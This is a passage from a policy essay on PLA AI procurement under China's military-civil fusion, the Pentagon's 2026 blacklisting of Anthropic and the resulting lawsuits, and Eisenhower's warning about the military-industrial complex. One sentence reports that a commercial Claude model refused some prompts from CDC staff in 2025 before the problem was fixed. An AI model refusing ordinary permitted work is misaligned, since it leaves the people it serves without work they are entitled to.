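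Much of Ding's data is old, so his scores may miss recent progress. They also describe peacetime, and China's leaders want a system that would work in a war. *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024) judges fusion a success largely by that wartime standard. Tobin worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden. The paper cites BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, which began as a military project and now has 58 working satellites and many commercial uses. It also cites China's shipbuilding capacity, which is roughly 232 times America's. The aircraft carrier *Fujian* shares assembly facilities with commercial ships, some of them for foreign customers. The paper also argues that the response to COVID-19 showed how quickly the Party can mobilize companies, officials and soldiers together.

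The shipyards are strong evidence that China shares facilities between civilian and military production, which would matter a great deal in a long war. They are weaker evidence about AI because state conglomerates dominate naval shipbuilding, so the government did not have to win over private companies as it must with AI developers. China's shipbuilding capacity also has causes other than fusion, including decades of export growth. Tobin and colleagues themselves named America's lead in AI, as of mid-2024, as one of two main obstacles to the strategy. Cheung wrote in 2025 that national strategic integration, which is supposed to provide mobilization, was "still in its infancy".

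### Who sells AI to the PLA

The best recent evidence on AI comes from the PLA's purchasing documents. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to identify the notices, and a person decided when the two disagreed. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes drones, virtual-reality training and data processing as well as AI models.

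Of the 3,789 organizations that appeared as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers focused on the 338 that had won two or more, after assigning subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations where they could identify them. Of these, 243 (72 percent) were nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. All 243 together won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

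The money was distributed very differently:

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Disclosed contract value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners but received about a quarter of the disclosed money. Shares of the money are approximate because more than a fifth of the contracts have no published value, and the proportion is higher for research institutions. Eleven of the 15 organizations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defense sector. China Electronics Technology Group, the state company that shares a laboratory with Baidu, won 90 contracts,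 while the most successful nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

Some of these vendors are also closer to the state than the term "nontraditional" implies. A former fighter jet designer at a state company founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments have invested heavily in it. It still counts as nontraditional because it does not describe itself as state-owned. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. According to McFaul and colleagues, this was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state conglomerates supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. Tengden is a success for fusion, but public money and a veteran of the state arms industry played a large part in it.

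Civilian universities also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets to test drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of military ties rates as low risk, won five. These contracts were for applied military work, so at least some of the cooperation involves more than signing agreements.

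The study found that the three types of supplier won about the same share of the contracts they bid on, 61 to 63 percent. These figures do not establish that small companies compete on equal terms with the conglomerates. Each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the figures leave out losing bids that ranked fourth or lower. They also leave out companies that never bid because they could not get a license.

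The contracts with published values total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. The data exclude classified purchases, which could be larger and go to quite different suppliers. Award notices also do not show whether the product worked or whether any unit uses it. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy caused the new companies to enter the market, since China's technology industry was growing rapidly anyway. They did not examine Pentagon contracts in the same way, so their numbers cannot be used to determine whether China draws on private AI companies more than the United States does.

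A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 of the PLA's public requests for AI-related proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to help officers choose targets, detect American ships and submarines, and make and spot deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

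Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying out ideas and building prototypes quickly. The requests were surprisingly specific about sensitive capabilities. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was probably trying to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual ones, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation.

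The CSET findings are compatible with Ding's low score for China. A company with a few dozen employees can write target-recognition software and sell it for $170,000, but it cannot build a submarine, so AI is one of the easiest military markets for newcomers to enter, while the conglomerates remain protected in major weapons. The 1,560 winning organizations, some of them state-owned, are also few for an economy of China's size. The PLA could therefore have many private AI suppliers while most private technology companies still do no defense work. Some of the difference may also be real progress, since the CSET data is newer than much of Ding's. The number of notices between May and December rose by a fifth from 2023 to 2024.

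A company that wins a small software contract still has to get its product into ships, aircraft and command posts, which are mostly built by state conglomerates, and deal with a purchasing system that China's leaders consider unreliable. War on the Rocks reports that plans for the next phase of military reform call for tighter budgets and stronger supervision to root out persistent corruption in major projects.

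## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic and Eisenhower's warning

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A company that signed such a contract could no longer forbid any legal use of its software.

In fall 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on their use of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits that resulted from the dispute, recounted this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District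 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection. For example, American agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers, and a model could combine millions of those records into profiles of individuals.

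### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them first. This second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which was hard to reconcile with labeling its maker a security risk.

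Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

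OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked a few days later.

On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation, which no American company had received before. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. In June a presidential memorandum extended the issue beyond Anthropic to other firms that limit government use of their technology.

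### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled on August 27 that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The government had argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but backed away from that claim in court. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

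A month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, from 2018. That law's list of risks includes acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. On that reading, openly stated contract terms could make a company a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her view. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

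Henderson's argument is stronger. If "manipulate" covers any restriction on use, then almost every software license creates a supply chain risk, and the word "maliciously" in the same list adds very little meaning.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, since it had reversed three major panel rulings since 2018 that favored the executive. Anthropic entered December with one designation struck down and the other in force, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its supply chain. The administration is not united. Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that the company was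 back in Trump's favor. A top Pentagon official promptly reaffirmed the blacklist.

### Who should set the limits

Michael defends the Pentagon by arguing that a private supplier should not set the military's rules while America's rivals build autonomous weapons. His point about private suppliers is a serious argument about democracy, because voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but cannot remove Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what capabilities they have.

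Some of the evidence supports this worry. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael also told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack could not wait on the phone for a company's permission. But the limits were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

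The second half of Michael's argument, about rivals, is weaker. If China fields autonomous weapons, the Pentagon has more reason to want reliable ones, but that does not make Claude more reliable. A rival's progress might justify accepting a higher risk of mistakes, and elected officials are entitled to make that choice, but they could have made it with another company's model.

The PLA's short deadlines for prototypes lend some support to CSET researchers' argument for closer ties between the military and AI labs. A military trying to match that pace needs help from engineers who know where their models fail and will say so, but a company that has watched the Pentagon blacklist a supplier may be slower to admit that its product is not ready. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, arguing that the company's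 position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

### Comparing the threats with China's conduct

In Vox, Sigal Samuel argued that the threats against Anthropic resembled China's conduct, as did the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that Cato joined.

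American law gives the government a clearer power to compel companies than Chinese law does. Kania and Laskai found no Chinese statute that requires companies to take part in military-civil fusion, whereas the Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to put defense orders first. It is unclear whether the Act also lets a president force a company to supply a product on terms it has rejected, and Hegseth did not carry out the threat. In practice, though, the Party can act without a statute. Trump sounded most like the leader of such a government when he warned Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out or he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply".

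Chinese companies that resist officials tend to do it quietly, as Didi did when it handed over its data in paper form. Amodei, by contrast, published his refusal a day before the deadline, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. The two courts disagree about whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. According to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's view is that the cause was contract terms, "Not Its Speech". Even if that is correct, companies now know that they can be designated a supply chain risk for refusing the government's terms.

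The comparison with China fails most clearly on access to courts. Anthropic made the government hand over internal memos, forced it to abandon its main technical claim and won a ruling against the president's order. Chinese companies can sue some government agencies, but the country's administrative litigation law excludes acts of state in national defense, and the courts answer to the Party. American courts have limits too. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. Anthropic waited almost six months for Lin's final ruling.

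The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, and the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Restrictions that went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases caused most of that harm. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have barred a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes that government lawyers later told the court contractors could use Claude for other work. Lin struck the order down.

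Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, fared worse than Amodei after he criticized China's financial regulators in an October 2020 speech. Within two weeks they had halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of his payments company, Ant. Ma largely disappeared from public view. Regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only cause. Amodei kept giving his opinions, and his company kept preparing to sell shares.

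Samuel and Cato are right about the threats themselves. A government that says it will either seize a company's product or ruin its business is trying to make refusal impossible, which is what American officials had accused Beijing of doing. The Pentagon failed because Anthropic could publish its reasons, sue and keep most of its customers. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, though, the next company will have less protection. Ding's point that coercion destroys the trust needed for long-term cooperation would then also apply to the Pentagon.

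### Eisenhower's farewell address

Dwight Eisenhower addressed the country on television on January 17, 1961, three days before he left the presidency. He had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe during the Second World War, and he thought the United States needed a strong military. He called Soviet ideology hostile, "ruthless in purpose, and insidious in method", and expected the danger to last indefinitely. He said American arms had to be "mighty, ready for instant action".

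Eisenhower said that the country had no permanent arms industry until the Second World War, because civilian manufacturers could switch to making weapons when needed. Modern war left no time for that, so the United States had been "compelled to create a permanent armaments industry of vast proportions". Three and a half million people worked in the defense establishment, and the country spent more on military security each year than the net income of all its corporations. Eisenhower recognized the "imperative need" for this, but warned that the combination of the military and the arms industry, which he called the military-industrial complex, could acquire "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

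The words "whether sought or unsought" include influence that arises without corruption. Suppose a missile plant employs 5,000 people in one congressional district. Its managers believe in the missile, the officers who will fire it want more, and the local representative wants to keep the jobs. All of them may be sincere, and Congress will still hear much more from them than from anyone who thinks the country has enough missiles.

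Eisenhower also discussed research, which had become so expensive that the government paid for a growing share of it. He warned that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars, and that public policy might "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Both sides in the Anthropic dispute could quote him. Hegseth's statement that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces resembles the second warning, while the government's use of its purchasing power to punish a research company for its terms is closer to the danger described in the first.

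Eisenhower accepted that the United States faced a dangerous rival, and he warned that the arms industry needed to meet that threat could gain too much influence. If China's military use of AI is as dangerous as American officials say, the United States will need a larger military AI industry, and that industry will have more influence over Congress, the Pentagon and public opinion. A greater threat therefore makes his warning more relevant. Officials who cite China in response to it would still have to explain what will keep the industry's influence in check.

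President Joe Biden applied the speech to technology companies in his own farewell address on January 15, 2025, when he warned of a "tech-industrial complex". He was more concerned with concentrated wealth, misinformation and AI than with weapons. *The Trillion Dollar War Machine*, a 2025 book by William Hartung and Ben Freeman, stays closer to Eisenhower's subject and criticizes the growing political influence of military technology companies as well as the older contractors.

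AI companies differ from the arms makers of 1961. A missile manufacturer had one customer, whereas Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon's business, so it was independent enough to refuse the Pentagon's demands. A company with civilian customers can still do harm. An AI developer that advises the government on the Chinese threat, sells it technology to counter that threat, and supplies the software that millions of people use to look things up could have more influence than any missile maker had.

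### The missile gap

Eisenhower had recently seen a threat exaggerated. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies soon projected that the Soviets could have hundreds of such missiles within a few years, far more than the United States. Politicians and newspapers called this the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

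The estimates rested largely on what Soviet factories might be able to produce. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had not revealed large deployments, but the planes had covered only part of the country, and Eisenhower could not publish the secret photographs to reassure voters. Air Force intelligence gave some of the highest figures, and the Air Force was also asking for more missiles. In his last State of the Union message, five days before the farewell address, Eisenhower said the missile gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction. Satellite photographs settled the question in September 1961, when a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

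The Soviet threat was nonetheless real, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had built a very large missile force. The mistake was to treat what a rival could do as what it had already done, and the people with the most alarming estimates stood to benefit from them. American arguments about China carry a similar risk. Officials have described Chinese authorities' legal power to demand technology as if companies were already handing everything over, and some of the Americans who warn most loudly about China's AI sell AI to the Pentagon. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to seek estimates from people who don't share it. Secrecy may also hide Chinese strength, for example in the PLA's classified purchases.

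### Whether weakness is the greater danger

The best reply to Eisenhower is that a country can lose its liberty by being unprepared. It can be defeated, or face a rival strong enough to dictate terms without a war. It can also give up its own freedoms in a panic. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 8 in 1787 that nations in constant danger eventually become "willing to run the risk of being less free". After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. If Chinese AI crippled American power grids or sank a fleet near Taiwan, a frightened Congress might give the president powers over AI companies far harsher than anything Hegseth threatened. Building military AI beforehand, with time for testing and debate, could prevent that.

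This is a good argument for military AI, and Eisenhower accepted a version of it when he said that the country could no longer risk "emergency improvisation". It is a much weaker argument for removing limits on how the government uses AI at home, because a ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not leave a ship undefended. The limit on autonomous weapons is a harder case, because a human who must approve each shot may be too slow against a swarm of drones.

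### When an AI mobilization would end

Mobilization for the Second World War had an obvious end in Japan's surrender in August 1945, after which the government canceled contracts and sent soldiers home. The Cold War lasted longer, but after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American military spending fell by roughly a third from its 1980s peak. The arms industry shrank and consolidated but survived.

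Nobody has named a comparable condition for an AI mobilization justified by China. A lead over China would not work, because companies can lose a lead and can always say that theirs is too small. An end to military-civil fusion would not work either, because Chinese officials have probably dropped the phrase while keeping the policy, so whether they mention it could not show that the danger had passed. A verified agreement to limit certain weapons would be a better condition, though inspectors can count missile silos far more easily than they can check what a model in a data center is doing. If the competition lasts as long as China is powerful, American policy cannot end it, and the mobilization is permanent.

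Congress could still put an expiry date on each new power, so that officials would have to justify renewing it with current evidence. Expiry dates do not guarantee that a power will end, however. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War and has renewed it more than 50 times.
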